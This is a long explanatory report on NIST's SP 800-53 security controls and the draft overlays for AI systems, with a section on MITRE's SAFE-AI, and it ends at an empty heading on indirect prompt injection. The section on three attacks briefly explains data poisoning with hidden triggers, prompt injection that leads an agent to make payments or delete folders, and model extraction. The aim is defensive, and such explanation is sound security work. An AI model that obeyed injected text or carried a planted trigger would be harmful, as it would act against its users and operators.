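# Security control overlays for AI systems, including multi-agent deployments

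## Controls, baselines and overlays

A security control overlay is a reusable set of security requirements, adapted from a general catalogue to fit one technology, sector or use. The most important US catalogue is Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published since 2005. Its entries, called controls, are safeguards that an organisation implements and an assessor can check, such as keeping a log or limiting what each user may do. NIST wrote an overlay for industrial equipment years before it began drafting overlays for AI, which now include one for predictive AI. An overlay mostly records changes to the catalogue, so it is hard to read without first seeing an unchanged control.

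The Federal Information Security Modernization Act and the White House budget office's Circular A-130 require US federal agencies to apply a minimum set of the catalogue's controls to their information systems, including those that contractors run for them. National security systems fall outside the act and have separate guidance, which draws on the same controls. NIST encourages state, local and tribal governments and private companies to use the controls but does not require them to, and some non-federal bodies do. For example, Texas A&M System's *Updated Security Control Standards Catalog, September 2025* (2025) brought the state university system's own catalogue into line with NIST's latest release a week after it came out.

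The current edition, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is Revision 5, which NIST amends in numbered releases. NIST (2025) announced Release 5.2.0 on 27 August 2025. The release followed an executive order on cybersecurity and deals with software updates and patches. It added one control, SA-24, and two smaller items, SA-15(13) and SI-02(07). *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a running page that NIST last updated in July 2026, still listed 5.2.0 as the newest release. Most documents on overlays omit the leading zeros, so SI-02(07) and SI-2(7) are the same item.

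### One control taken apart

NIST sorts the controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control, AU for audit and accountability, and SC for system and communications protection. AU-4 is the fourth entry in the audit family. NIST numbers controls in the order it added them, not by rank, and never reuses a withdrawn control's number.

NIST uses AU-4, audit storage capacity, as an example of a control. It requires an organisation to allocate enough storage for audit records (the log of who did what on a system) to meet "organization-defined audit record retention requirements". The quoted phrase is an organisation-defined parameter, meaning that each organisation sets its own value. One agency might choose 90 days and another seven years. Until the organisation sets a value, an assessor can't determine whether it has enough storage.

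The discussion below the requirement is explanatory and not binding. In it, NIST notes that a system that runs out of log space may lose records or become unable to record. The entry then lists nine related controls, including AU-11, on how long to keep records, and AU-5, on what to do when logging fails. AU-4 has one control enhancement, AU-4(1), which calls for moving the records to a different system or medium at a frequency the organisation sets. An enhancement adds function or strength to its base control, and an organisation that selects AU-4(1) must also implement AU-4. The entry ends with a section for references to other publications, which is empty for AU-4.

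The text prescribes a capability and leaves the means open. Two agencies can both satisfy AU-4 with quite different equipment.

### Impact levels and baselines

Few systems need every control in the catalogue. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, provides three starting sets of controls, or baselines, for systems of low, moderate and high impact, plus a separate baseline for privacy. An agency chooses among the three by using a federal standard, FIPS 199, to rate how much harm would follow if the system lost confidentiality (the wrong people read the data), integrity (someone alters the data or the system) or availability (the system is down when people need it). A limited adverse effect counts as low, a serious one as moderate, and a severe or catastrophic one as high.

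A system's ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability often differ. An agency's payroll system, for example, might be rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity but low for availability, because staff can wait a day for a payslip. The highest rating sets the level for the whole system, so payroll is a moderate-impact system. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) justifies this "high water mark" on the ground that the three security objectives depend on one another, so a compromise of one usually ends up affecting the others.

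Higher baselines contain more controls and more enhancements. The low baseline has AC-2, account management, without enhancements, the moderate baseline has it with six, and the high baseline has it with eight. AC-6, least privilege (giving each user or program only the access it needs), is not in the low baseline. AC-3(2), which requires two people to approve an action, is in none of the three baselines, so an organisation that wants it has to add it.

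NIST's stated assumptions for the baselines are that systems have several users, are networked and serve general purposes, that the information in them lasts for at least days or weeks, and that the organisation has the staff and money to implement the controls. If one of these assumptions is false for a system, some baseline controls may not apply. NIST left other conditions out of the baselines, including insider threats, advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who stay inside a network for a long time) and systems that communicate across different security domains. An organisation that faces any of those will probably need more than its baseline. A technology that breaks the assumptions is therefore a good candidate for an overlay.

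### Tailoring

Having picked a baseline, the organisation adjusts it. NIST describes six operations, and the payroll system can go through all of them.

The agency begins with common controls, which a system can inherit from elsewhere. If the data centre already has guards and fire protection, the payroll team need not implement those controls again, but the system's owner must still judge whether the inherited protection is strong enough. Next, scoping removes controls that do not apply, such as wireless controls for a system with no wireless networking. The agency may also be able to drop CP-2(1), an enhancement to the contingency plan, if a risk assessment supports the decision. CP-2(1) serves only availability, and payroll rated low on availability before the high water mark raised the whole system to moderate.

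If an agency cannot implement a necessary control, or the control would interfere with its work, it chooses a compensating control that gives comparable protection. For example, an office with too few people to separate duties can audit more often or screen its staff more strictly. The agency also sets the control parameters, and these values become part of the control. If it enters seven years in AU-4, the assessor will check for seven years. The agency can supplement the baseline with other controls from the catalogue, such as one that protects against a dishonest payroll clerk. It can also add specification information, such as which server must hold the logs, as long as this does not change the control's wording or intent.

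The agency may not remove controls just because they are inconvenient. It must account for every control in the baseline, record in the system's security plan why it removed any of them, and get the responsible officials to approve the plan. It must keep any control that a law or federal policy requires.

### How an assessor checks a control

A third volume, SP 800-53A, gives a procedure for assessing each control. The procedures are meant to verify that controls are in place, meet their stated objectives and produce the security or privacy outcomes the organisation wants (NIST, 2022). An organisation can carry out the assessment itself or use an outside assessor, as NIST (2021) noted when it released the draft. Each procedure contains determination statements, the specific points an assessor has to settle. For AU-4, these are whether the agency has set a retention requirement and whether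 it has allocated enough storage to meet it.

The assessor has three methods: examine, interview and test. The online notes *800-53a*, which reproduce parts of the volume, define examining as reviewing, inspecting, observing, studying or analysing an object. The object may be a document, a technical mechanism or an activity such as making backups. Interviewing means questioning the people responsible. Testing means running a mechanism or an activity under set conditions and comparing the result with what should happen. For AU-4, an assessor might read the retention policy and the storage settings, ask the administrators what they do when the disk fills up, and then generate enough log entries to fill it and observe the result.

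The methods can give different results. A policy may be in order while the mechanism that enforces it has not run for months, and only a test would reveal that. NIST also acknowledges that assessing controls one at a time has a weakness, because protection seldom comes from a single control. Secure remote log-in, for instance, requires several controls working together, and the failure of one may or may not matter. NIST therefore suggests grouping controls by the capability they jointly provide and judging each failure by its effect on that capability.

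### From tailoring to an overlay

Each organisation tailors a baseline for itself, often for a single system. Water utilities that each tailored the moderate baseline for their pumps would face much the same problems, so an overlay does the shared work once for all of them. According to NIST, an overlay's writers can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance for a particular application and set parameter values. Users then tailor the overlay further. An overlay can be stricter or laxer than the baseline it starts from. NIST does not require organisations to use the overlays it is writing for AI.

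*Navigating the NIST industrial control systems overlay* (2023) counted only three official NIST overlays, almost a decade after the idea appeared. The most fully developed one covers operational technology, which means computers that monitor or move physical equipment, such as those in industrial control, building automation and transport systems. In *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, known as SP 800-82, Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023) went through the baselines family by family. They marked each control as selected, added or removed, and wrote an "OT discussion" where the ordinary discussion was not enough.

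AC-17, remote access, shows a change to the baselines themselves. The numbers in brackets are enhancements.

| Impact level | AC-17 in NIST's baseline | AC-17 in the overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Base control only | Base control, (9) |
| Moderate | Base control, (1), (2), (3), (4) | Base control, (1), (2), (3), (4), (9), (10) |
| High | Base control, (1), (2), (3), (4) | Base control, (1), (2), (3), (4), (9), (10) |

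AC-17(9) is the ability to disconnect or disable remote access. None of the three baselines requires it for an office network. Stouffer and colleagues made it standard for every industrial system, even a low-impact one, because more of this equipment is becoming reachable from outside and operators may need to cut the connection to keep a plant stable and safe. They cautioned that using the disconnect should not disturb operations and that staff should be trained in it. AC-17(10) requires authentication of remote commands because an unauthorised command could injure or kill someone. Both rationales are plausible, but each is a single sentence that cites no incident or measurement.

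The overlay keeps other controls in the same baselines but changes how they apply. AC-11, device lock, belongs to the moderate and high baselines with or without the overlay. In a control room, unlike an office, a locked screen could delay an operator's response to an emergency. Stouffer and colleagues therefore allow the organisation to tailor the control where someone must respond at once, and to put the display in a room that only authorised people can enter. They treat AC-7, which limits failed log-on attempts, similarly because operators at many plants stay logged on around the clock. At those plants, the organisation can record the failed attempts and raise an alarm.

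The overlay also includes AU-4(1), the enhancement on transferring logs to alternate storage, in all three of its baselines, although none of the ordinary baselines include it.

### AI systems and three attacks on them

In planning its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), NIST grouped AI systems by what they do. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes predictive AI as analysing past data to forecast outcomes or behaviour, for example to recommend products, sort job applications or assess borrowers for credit. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a user's prompt. An AI agent uses a model to plan a task and carry it out through tools, such as a mail program or a code editor, with limited human supervision. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages or divide a task between them. The categories overlap, since most current agents contain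 a generative model.

AI systems run on ordinary servers and networks, so NIST bases its AI overlays on SP 800-53 controls. Many organisations already implement and assess these controls, so much of an AI system's protection can come from existing work, although some attacks go through the model.

Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from or the reference documents it consults when answering. A spam filter trained on mislabelled messages will let some spam through. A more careful attacker plants a trigger, so that the model behaves normally in testing and misbehaves only when a chosen phrase or image appears. Under FIPS 199, this is a loss of integrity, and it can happen long before the system is deployed.

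Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The attacker may type the text directly or, in the indirect form, hide it in a web page, e-mail or file that the model will read during a task. A chatbot may give a bad answer as a result, while an agent may make a payment or delete a folder, so the harm depends largely on which tools and permissions the agent has.

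In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by sending it many queries, recording the answers and training a second model to reproduce them. This breaches the model's confidentiality, but access control alone will not stop it, because the attacker may have a valid account and stay within its permissions on every query. Limiting the number of queries and monitoring them for unusual patterns make the copying slower and easier to notice.

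## NIST's draft overlay for predictive AI

NIST's first AI overlay covers predictive AI. The fullest version NIST has published is an annotated outline from January 2026, which contains eleven worked entries and names 48 more controls. Though unfinished, the outline shows how NIST plans to adapt individual controls to AI and how much of the AI-specific advice an assessor could enforce.

### From concept paper to outline

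On 14 August 2025, NIST (2025) released a concept paper for the series and opened a Slack channel for comments. The paper proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and the work of AI developers. CDO Magazine (2025) quoted NIST as planning for each use case to cover the model, its artefacts, related information in the surrounding infrastructure and "the security of the output". Artefacts are the files that make up a model or go into it, such as training data and weights (the numbers a model has learned).

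NIST justified the project in its concept paper on the grounds that AI systems, though mostly software, "introduce different security challenges than traditional software" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). Two NIST staff members put more weight on the similarities in a webinar, *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025). They said that the controls for AI would largely resemble those for any software and that many organisations might already have them. They also said that guidelines on AI security were often very high-level, and that they hoped to meet organisations' demand for guidance that could be assessed consistently.

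NIST first planned to publish a draft of one overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. Instead, on 8 January 2026, NIST (2026) issued the annotated outline as a discussion paper for a workshop six days later, and took comments until 13 February. In the outline, NIST announced five reports. IR 8605 would explain the method for the whole series, and four overlays would follow in this order: IR 8605A on predictive AI, 8605B on generative AI, 8605C for AI developers, and 8605D on single and multiple agents.

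NIST planned to release drafts of IR 8605 and 8605A by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June. The other drafts would appear through 2026 and 2027, and NIST would finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed neither draft when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026, and the January outline was still the newest overlay text there. NIST continued to publish on AI security in general. On 2 November, in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), it announced IR 8621, a report on a May workshop about AI incidents that drew more than 400 participants.

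In its October update to the project page, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, short for Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, and left its earlier documents unchanged. The renaming was in response to an executive order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stayed the same for the time being.

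The new name changed no controls, but it can cause confusion because the catalogue already used "SI" as the code for its system and information integrity family. SI-10, for example, is the control on checking inputs, and it applies to payroll systems as well as language models.

### Two versions of the method

NIST has described two ways of deriving an overlay. Pillitteri and Vassilev presented the 2025 version in four steps: identify the use, assess its cybersecurity risks, select and tailor controls for those risks, and compare the result with the organisation's existing controls.

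The slides use the example of generative AI for internal work, such as summarising documents. The risk assessment considered threat, vulnerability, likelihood and impact together, and identified risks specific to this use. The slides list thirteen, including prompt injection, data extraction and model poisoning. Model poisoning here means deliberate corruption that makes a model behave wrongly, biases it, hides a backdoor in it or degrades its performance.

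Pillitteri and Vassilev then listed eleven candidate controls against model poisoning. AC-6 restricts access, CM-2 keeps a record of the approved configuration, and CM-3 governs changes to it. SC-28 protects stored files, and SC-32 divides the system into partitions so that a break-in at one point does not give access to the rest. SI-3 and SI-4 detect malicious code and unusual activity. SI-7 and its enhancement SI-7(1) check whether anyone has altered software or data, SI-10 checks inputs, and SR-3 covers suppliers. Pillitteri and Vassilev called the example notional and left the list open. They did not tailor any of the eleven controls, and the slide lists only general tailoring operations, such as setting parameters and choosing compensating controls.

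The last step is the gap analysis, which must show what AI-specific risks the existing controls address. Pillitteri and Vassilev pointed out that organisations do not apply every control to every component. For example, a company that runs integrity checks under SI-7 on its operating systems, but not on the file that holds its model's weights, is still exposed to model poisoning.

Only the organisation can make that comparison, because it depends on what is already in place there. An overlay for thousands of organisations cannot account for what each one has in place, so the 2026 version uses a standard assumption. NIST starts with its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2e2025, and maps the attacks and their mitigations to SP 800-53 controls. It assumes that the organisation has already implemented those controls that belong to the moderate baseline, and then tailors the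 controls for the use in question.

Starting from a taxonomy makes the derivation easier to check, because a reader can take an attack from the list and see whether NIST has matched a control to it. But neither the taxonomy nor the outline rates how likely or damaging each attack would be in a particular factory or personnel office. NIST assumes that each organisation has its own risk management process and will use it to set priorities.

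### Predictive maintenance and résumé screening

The concept paper had four scenarios for predictive AI, which NIST cut to two in the outline. Each now covers both models on the organisation's own premises and models that another company hosts in the cloud.

In the first scenario, a model analyses proprietary sensor or monitoring data from equipment, predicts failures and automatically creates work orders for preventive maintenance. The organisation later updates the model based on which maintenance proved necessary. In the second, a model scans résumés from the public, predicts which candidates will succeed and carries out the initial screening. The organisation updates this model after both successful and unsuccessful interviews and hires.

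NIST considers risks at three stages of a model's life: training, deployment and maintenance, which includes later updates. In both scenarios the results go back into the model, so an attacker could poison it even after it enters service. Poisoning the equipment-maintenance model would usually require tampering with sensors or repair records. Anyone can send a résumé to the hiring model, but an ordinary applicant cannot write the interview result that the model later learns from, so evasion may be the easier attack there. Evasion means crafting an input that a trained model will misjudge, such as a résumé with keywords in white text that a human reader would not see.

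The controls do not yet reflect these differences. The eleven worked entries apply to predictive AI in general, and none mentions sensors, work orders, résumés or job applicants. The third step of the method, tailoring the controls to the use, has barely begun.

### What an entry contains

Every entry first gives the control's number and name, whether the control is in the moderate baseline, and the stages at which it applies ("continuous" means it applies throughout). It then lists any assumptions, such as an existing company-wide process that the AI system can share. In the main part, the tailoring, NIST can recommend parameter values, change the wording of the requirement, add to the discussion, and suggest related controls or further references. The entry ends with code numbers for the relevant attacks in the taxonomy.

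| Control | In moderate baseline | Stages | Main point of the added discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Yes | Continuous | Give people, services and models only the access they need |
| CM-2, baseline configuration | Yes | Training, maintenance | Include machine learning software, data pipelines and model settings |
| CM-4, impact analyses | Yes | Continuous | Examine how even minor changes affect the model's behaviour |
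| RA-5, vulnerability monitoring and scanning | Yes | Continuous | Extend scanning to machine learning libraries and model files |
| SI-4(2), automated real-time analysis | Yes | Continuous | Watch data, algorithms and model responses for signs of attack |
| SA-11(2), threat modelling and vulnerability analyses | No | Training, deployment | Keep the analysis current from development to deployment |
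| SA-15(1), quality metrics | No | Training, deployment | Hold back models that miss the organisation's quality metrics |
| SA-15(8), reuse of threat and vulnerability information | No | Training, deployment, maintenance | Apply lessons from earlier predictive systems |
| SC-5(3), denial-of-service detection and monitoring | No | Deployment, maintenance | Watch for harmful inputs, uncontrolled queries and runaway retraining |
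| SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | No | Deployment, maintenance | Keep the model and its training data from leaking out through use |
| SI-3(8), detect unauthorised commands | No | Continuous | Screen what goes into the model for commands |

Six of the eleven controls are not in the moderate baseline. All eleven entries add discussion text, only RA-5 sets a parameter, and none changes a requirement.

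An organisation with only the moderate baseline would therefore take on six new requirements if it adopted the overlay. All six use the catalogue's general wording, and the AI-specific advice is in the non-binding discussions. For example, NIST writes in the discussion of SA-15(1) that it does not expect organisations to deploy a model that fails their quality metrics. This would be a useful rule, but the requirement itself does not cover withholding a model.

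There are reasons to leave the wording of the requirements unchanged. SP 800-53A already has an assessment procedure for each control, and Pillitteri and Vassilev listed the reuse of those procedures as an advantage of overlays. If NIST reworded a requirement, it would probably have to write new determination statements too. In SP 800-53B, NIST also cautions organisations against altering a control's original language when they add implementation details. Overlay writers have more freedom, and the overlay format has a place for changes to the wording, which NIST has not used yet.

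The attack codes need work too. NIST prints them without names, so readers have to look up codes such as "NISTAML.031" in the taxonomy. The mapping is also uneven. The discussion of SI-4(2) covers poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract information about the model, but the entry lists only one code.

### AC-6 and RA-5: extending controls from the baseline

AC-6, least privilege, applies to users and to the programs that act for them. The moderate baseline includes six of its enhancements, such as AC-6(7), a review of users' privileges, and AC-6(9), a log of each use of a privileged function.

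In the overlay's discussion, NIST applies the principle to services, models, data pipelines and AI agents as well as people. It suggests that organisations consider giving training pipelines, inference services (which run the finished model on new data) and monitoring agents their own identities. The accounts for these services should have access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. NIST expects the necessary permissions to change over the model's life, and notes that an organisation may manage them through its existing company-wide identity and access system.

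The maintenance scenario shows why separate identities help. The service that predicts failures has to read sensor data and create work orders, but it does not need to write to the training data or replace the model. If it shares an account with the training pipeline, an attacker who takes over the service can do both, and the log will not show which program made the change.

An assessor could use this discussion to interpret the general requirement, since a shared account with broad access is hard to reconcile with least privilege. But NIST only asks organisations to "consider" separate identities. AC-2(9) in the catalogue offers a firmer way to get the same result, because under it an organisation may permit only shared accounts that meet conditions it has defined. The organisation could define the conditions so that no training or inference service qualifies, and an assessor could then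 check for violations. AC-2(9) is not in any of the three baselines or among the outline's 59 controls.

RA-5 requires an organisation to monitor and scan its systems for vulnerabilities at a frequency it sets, and when it learns of new vulnerabilities that might affect them. It must also analyse the results, fix genuine problems within a set time and share what it has learned with those who need it.

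The outline has one parameter, scan frequency, and NIST sets it only partly. The organisation would scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at "organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". An assessor can check for the first two by comparing scan dates with release dates, but the organisation chooses the intervals for the third.

The word "significant" will also be hard to apply, because both scenarios involve regular updates. A company that retrains its maintenance model every week could argue that no single update is significant, even though the model may be very different after a year from the one it scanned at deployment. The overlay could close this gap by requiring, for example, a scan after any retraining on new data or after a set number of updates.

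In its discussion of RA-5, NIST asks organisations to adapt their existing scanning tools to predictive AI systems, which contain frequently changing specialised libraries, short-lived computing resources and several kinds of model file. This would help them find conventional flaws, such as an old version of a machine learning library with a known security hole. A scanner would not ordinarily detect a hidden trigger that someone had trained into the model, because there is no faulty version number or setting to match. NIST names no tool or technique for finding such triggers.

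### SC-7(10) and SI-3(8): adding controls from outside it

SC-7 is the control on protecting a system's boundaries. Its tenth enhancement, which myctrl.tools' *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration* reproduces from the catalogue, requires an organisation to prevent the exfiltration of information and to test for exfiltration at a frequency it sets. Exfiltration means getting information out of a system without permission, and the control covers accidental leaks too. Most of the catalogue's suggested techniques concern network traffic. An organisation can disconnect external interfaces it does not need, compare the volume and type of traffic with what it expects, or look for beaconing, the regular signals an infected machine sends to an attacker.

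In the overlay, NIST applies the control to information that leaves through ordinary use of the model. An attacker who sends queries and studies the answers may learn about the model or its training data without any suspicious file crossing the network, and can then use that knowledge in a more sophisticated attack. NIST therefore suggests that exfiltration tests look for seeding, where an attacker introduces data into the model, making it easier to extract more. According to NIST's taxonomy, which the overlay quotes, extraction works better the more the attacker already knows. How often to test may depend on how sensitive the data are and how critical the system is.

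This extension is worthwhile because traffic analysis alone could miss an extraction attack that looks like normal business, but it is difficult to assess. The requirement is to "prevent" exfiltration, yet a useful model has to give answers, and every answer reveals a little about it. An organisation can slow extraction by limiting queries or returning less detail, such as a decision in place of a score. An assessor would have to decide how much slowing counts as prevention, because NIST gives no threshold. NIST also leaves the frequency of tests blank.

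The entry's assumption is weaker than its discussion. NIST applies SC-7(10) to deployment and maintenance but not to training, reasoning that exfiltration may have less impact during development, when ordinary IT methods may be able to prevent it. This confuses the likelihood of theft with its impact. A training environment may hold the complete training data and every version of the model, so a thief who got in could take more than they could by querying the deployed model for months.

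In the catalogue, SI-3(8) is part of the control on malicious code and requires an organisation to detect unauthorised operating system commands that pass through the kernel's programming interface. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and other programs call on it to read files, start processes or use the network. The organisation lists the commands and the hardware to monitor, and chooses whether the system issues a warning, records the command or blocks it.

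NIST's discussion for predictive AI calls for detecting unauthorised activity at every access point of the model, during training and afterwards. The software that takes in data should check for system-level commands, much as web applications check for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. Even a command that cannot run where it was submitted deserves attention, because the attacker may use the system's response to refine the next attempt.

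The requirement in SI-3(8) does not fit well with the discussion. An organisation could satisfy the requirement as written by monitoring its kernel, without ever examining the résumés or sensor readings that go into its model. Another that screens every input might fail an assessment because it does not monitor the kernel. NIST should either modify the requirement or move the advice to SI-10, on input validation, which it already proposes to add.

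Screening for commands also covers only some attacks on a predictive model. A filter can look for the syntax of SQL injection, but sensor readings designed to hide a failing bearing contain only plausible numbers. Detecting them would take the kind of monitoring that NIST describes under SI-4(2), which compares activity with what is normal for the model.

### The 48 further controls

NIST lists another 48 controls and enhancements by number and name only, for possible inclusion. They come from 11 of the catalogue's 20 families. System and information integrity has the most, with 14, followed by system acquisition with 8 and communications protection with 6. NIST describes the selection as incomplete and invites suggestions for controls that SP 800-53 does not contain.

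Several of the controls deal with what enters and leaves a model. SI-10 requires checks on inputs, SI-10(3) requires the system to behave predictably when it receives invalid inputs, and SI-15 requires checks on outputs. SI-10(5) restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. A factory can list its own sensors and reject everything else, but an employer cannot restrict applications to people it already trusts, although it can accept only certain file types and strip out hidden text. An entry for SI-10(5) would have to treat the two scenarios separately to be of much use.

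A second set protects the model and its components from tampering. It includes SI-7 on integrity checks, SI-7(5) on automatic responses when a check fails, CM-5 on who may make changes, SR-4 on provenance (a record of where a component came from) and SR-11 on whether components are authentic. These matter most when an organisation downloads a model or dataset from someone else. Process isolation (SC-39), partitioning (SC-32) and separate test environments (CM-4(1)) would limit how far damage from a compromised component could spread.

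At least eight of the proposed controls concern personal information, and they fit résumé screening far better than equipment maintenance. They include PT-4 on consent, PT-7 on specific categories of personal information, SI-12(2) on minimizing personal information in testing and training, and SI-18 on the accuracy of personal information. SI-19(6) calls for differential privacy, which adds random noise so that a result reveals very little about any one person in the data. A company whose maintenance model uses only vibration and temperature readings would have little reason to implement any of these controls. If NIST keeps both scenarios in one overlay, it will need to mark which controls apply to each.

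The rest are mostly general practices, such as event logging (AU-2), penetration testing (CA-8) and continuous monitoring (CA-7), but a few are surprising. PE-9(2) requires automatic voltage controls, and PE-14(2) requires alarms for environmental conditions such as temperature. Both protect computing equipment, but NIST does not explain why predictive AI needs them more than other systems do. SA-17(3), formal correspondence, is among the most demanding items in the catalogue, and few developers do what it requires even for ordinary software. They must write a formal specification of the security-relevant parts of a system and show, by proof as far as feasible, that the specification is consistent with the system's security policy.

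Nine of the eleven candidate controls from the webinar's model-poisoning example reappear in the outline, two as worked entries and seven as further controls. The outline omits SI-7(1), the enhancement on integrity checks, and SR-3, on supply chain processes. NIST may have left them out because the example concerned generative AI and the overlay covers predictive AI, but poisoning threatens both kinds.

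### The assumption of a moderate baseline

The outline assumes that the AI system has a moderate impact rating under FIPS 199 and that the organisation has implemented the moderate baseline. NIST asked reviewers to comment on the baseline assumption in particular and encouraged them to suggest other ways of identifying the controls an organisation already has. It said it intended to revisit the matter.

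The assumption keeps the overlay short. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 MODERATE* counts 287 controls in the moderate baseline, including enhancements, and repeating them all would make the advice on AI hard to find. The assumption is also reasonable for a federal agency with moderate-impact systems, because the agency must start from those controls anyway.

Elsewhere, it is much less safe to assume that the baseline controls are already in place. NIST acknowledges in SP 800-53B that municipalities, first responders and small businesses may lack the staff or money it assumed when setting the baselines. A small company can rent a résumé-screening service in an afternoon without having any of the 287 controls. It might then treat the overlay as a complete list of what secure AI requires, and test for exfiltration under SC-7(10) before it has a properly configured firewall under SC-7.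 The outline makes this mistake too easy, because NIST allows an enhancement to appear without its base control and assumes that the organisation already has the base control.

The impact rating will not always be moderate either. If a missed prediction could let a turbine fail and injure people, the maintenance system may well be high-impact. The high baseline includes controls that would help against attacks on a model, such as AC-2(12), which requires monitoring accounts for atypical use and could expose someone copying a model through a valid account. Neither the moderate baseline nor the outline includes AC-2(12), though SI-4(2) partly overlaps with it. AC-6 is not in the low baseline, so an organisation with a low-impact system may never have implemented it. NIST's industrial overlay avoided this problem by showing the changes at all three levels.

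Both scenarios allow for cloud hosting, where the customer cannot implement controls inside the provider's systems. The customer can inherit the provider's controls but must judge whether they protect it well enough, which may be hard without access to the provider's records. For the three acquisition controls, SA-11(2), SA-15(1) and SA-15(8), NIST assumes that the same methods and metrics apply whether the organisation or a vendor develops the model. A large agency may be able to require this by contract, but a small customer of a big provider usually has to accept the standard terms.

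An organisation may have implemented every control in its baseline without applying them to its AI system. The gap analysis in the 2025 method made this point, which is the main thing lost in the 2026 version. For example, an organisation may have passed an assessment of its servers and office network before its data scientists set up a separate cluster for training models. Its records would show AC-6, CM-2 and RA-5 as implemented, but the cluster might have none of these controls in place. NIST's added discussions partly make up for this loss. In the discussion for CM-2, NIST warns that existing configurations may not cover machine learning libraries or model architectures.

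NIST could keep the overlay short without assuming so much. Each entry already has a field for assumptions, but it now contains general remarks, such as a note that malicious code protections "may already exist". NIST could use the field to name the few baseline controls the entry depends on and require the organisation to confirm that they cover the AI system. For SC-7(10), these might be SC-7 for the network boundary, AC-3 for enforcing access and AU-2 for logging queries. A federal agency could confirm them from its existing assessments, and a small business would learn which controls it had to put in place first.

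## MITRE's SAFE-AI

Four months before NIST announced its AI overlays, a team at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, had matched SP 800-53 controls to threats against AI systems. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) did this in *SAFE-AI* because NIST had not yet issued controls for AI. They warned that assessors accustomed to conventional systems might overlook AI-specific threats, and they wanted to help assessors without changing their usual procedures.

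SAFE-AI covers 40 threats and 100 controls, with interview questions for every control. Like an overlay, it selects controls from the catalogue and adds guidance for one technology, but it is not an official overlay and no agency has to use it. Unlike NIST's outline, it is complete, though it leaves the parameters blank for each organisation to fill in.

### ATLAS

Most of the threats correspond to entries in ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI. MITRE launched it in June 2021 with 30 techniques and 13 case studies, and modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks (MITRE, 2021). Both catalogues have a column for each tactic, which is an attacker's goal, such as getting into a system or stealing data. Each column lists the techniques for achieving that goal. One technique can serve several tactics. In the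 version Kressel and colleagues used, prompt injection appears under four, including initial access and privilege escalation.

The entries in ATLAS come from real attacks and from demonstrations by security researchers. For example, MITRE (2023) describes a case in which attackers deceived a foreign tax authority's face recognition system and caused losses of more than $77 million. The US Defense Department also draws on ATLAS for its AI guidance. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy, sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Hamin (2026) is a new draft of that taxonomy.

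A catalogue of observed attacks could help an organisation decide what to deal with first. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), each technique has had a maturity label since September 2025. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. SAFE-AI was published before these labels existed and does not rank its 40 threats in any other way.

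### Four system elements

Kressel and colleagues divide an AI system into four elements. The environment is the infrastructure, network, computing power and storage. The AI platform is the application software, the AI software and the operating system. The AI model is the program that turns inputs into outputs, and the AI data are the data used to train and tune it. An organisation must address each risk in at least one of the four.

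Each row of the main table covers one threat. It explains the concern, lists controls under the relevant elements and gives a related ATLAS code. It also describes the residual risk, which is the risk the security measures do not remove. The organisation has to accept that risk, transfer it (to an insurer, for example) or manage it in another way.

In the row for loss of models, where an attacker destroys or corrupts a model, AC-6, least privilege, appears under all four elements. AU-2, event logging, appears under the platform and the model. SI-20, tainting, appears only under the model. Tainting means planting marks in information so that its owner can recognise a stolen copy.

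Repeating AC-6 for each of the four elements is useful because the work differs. In the environment it limits who can administer the servers, and for the data it limits who can alter the training set. NIST's outline lets an organisation count AC-6 as implemented even if its training cluster lacks it, which is harder to do when the assessor asks about each element separately.

The division works less well for material that a model reads during use. A web page or an incoming e-mail can carry an attack, but under the definitions it is not AI data because it is not training or tuning data.

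### Changes to the Risk Management Framework

Federal agencies generally secure their systems by following NIST's Risk Management Framework (RMF), which is separate from the voluntary AI RMF. The RMF has seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. SAFE-AI changes the prepare, select and assess steps.

The prepare step has 18 tasks, and Kressel and colleagues add to four of them. The agency should find AI experts to help manage the risks, reconsider how much AI risk it will tolerate, use SAFE-AI in its organisation-wide risk assessment, and check that its common controls suit AI systems. In the select step, the agency uses the threat table to choose controls, tailor them and allocate them to the four elements, and it records the result in the system security plan. In the assess step, the assessors add SAFE-AI's interview questions to their plan, but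 the format of their reports doesn't change.

Kressel and colleagues expect the controls on an AI service to be mostly hybrid, meaning the provider implements part of a control and the customer implements the rest. The agency must work out who is responsible for which part. This approach is more realistic for a rented model than NIST's assumption that the same methods apply regardless of who develops the model.

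### Indirect prompt injection, from threat to question

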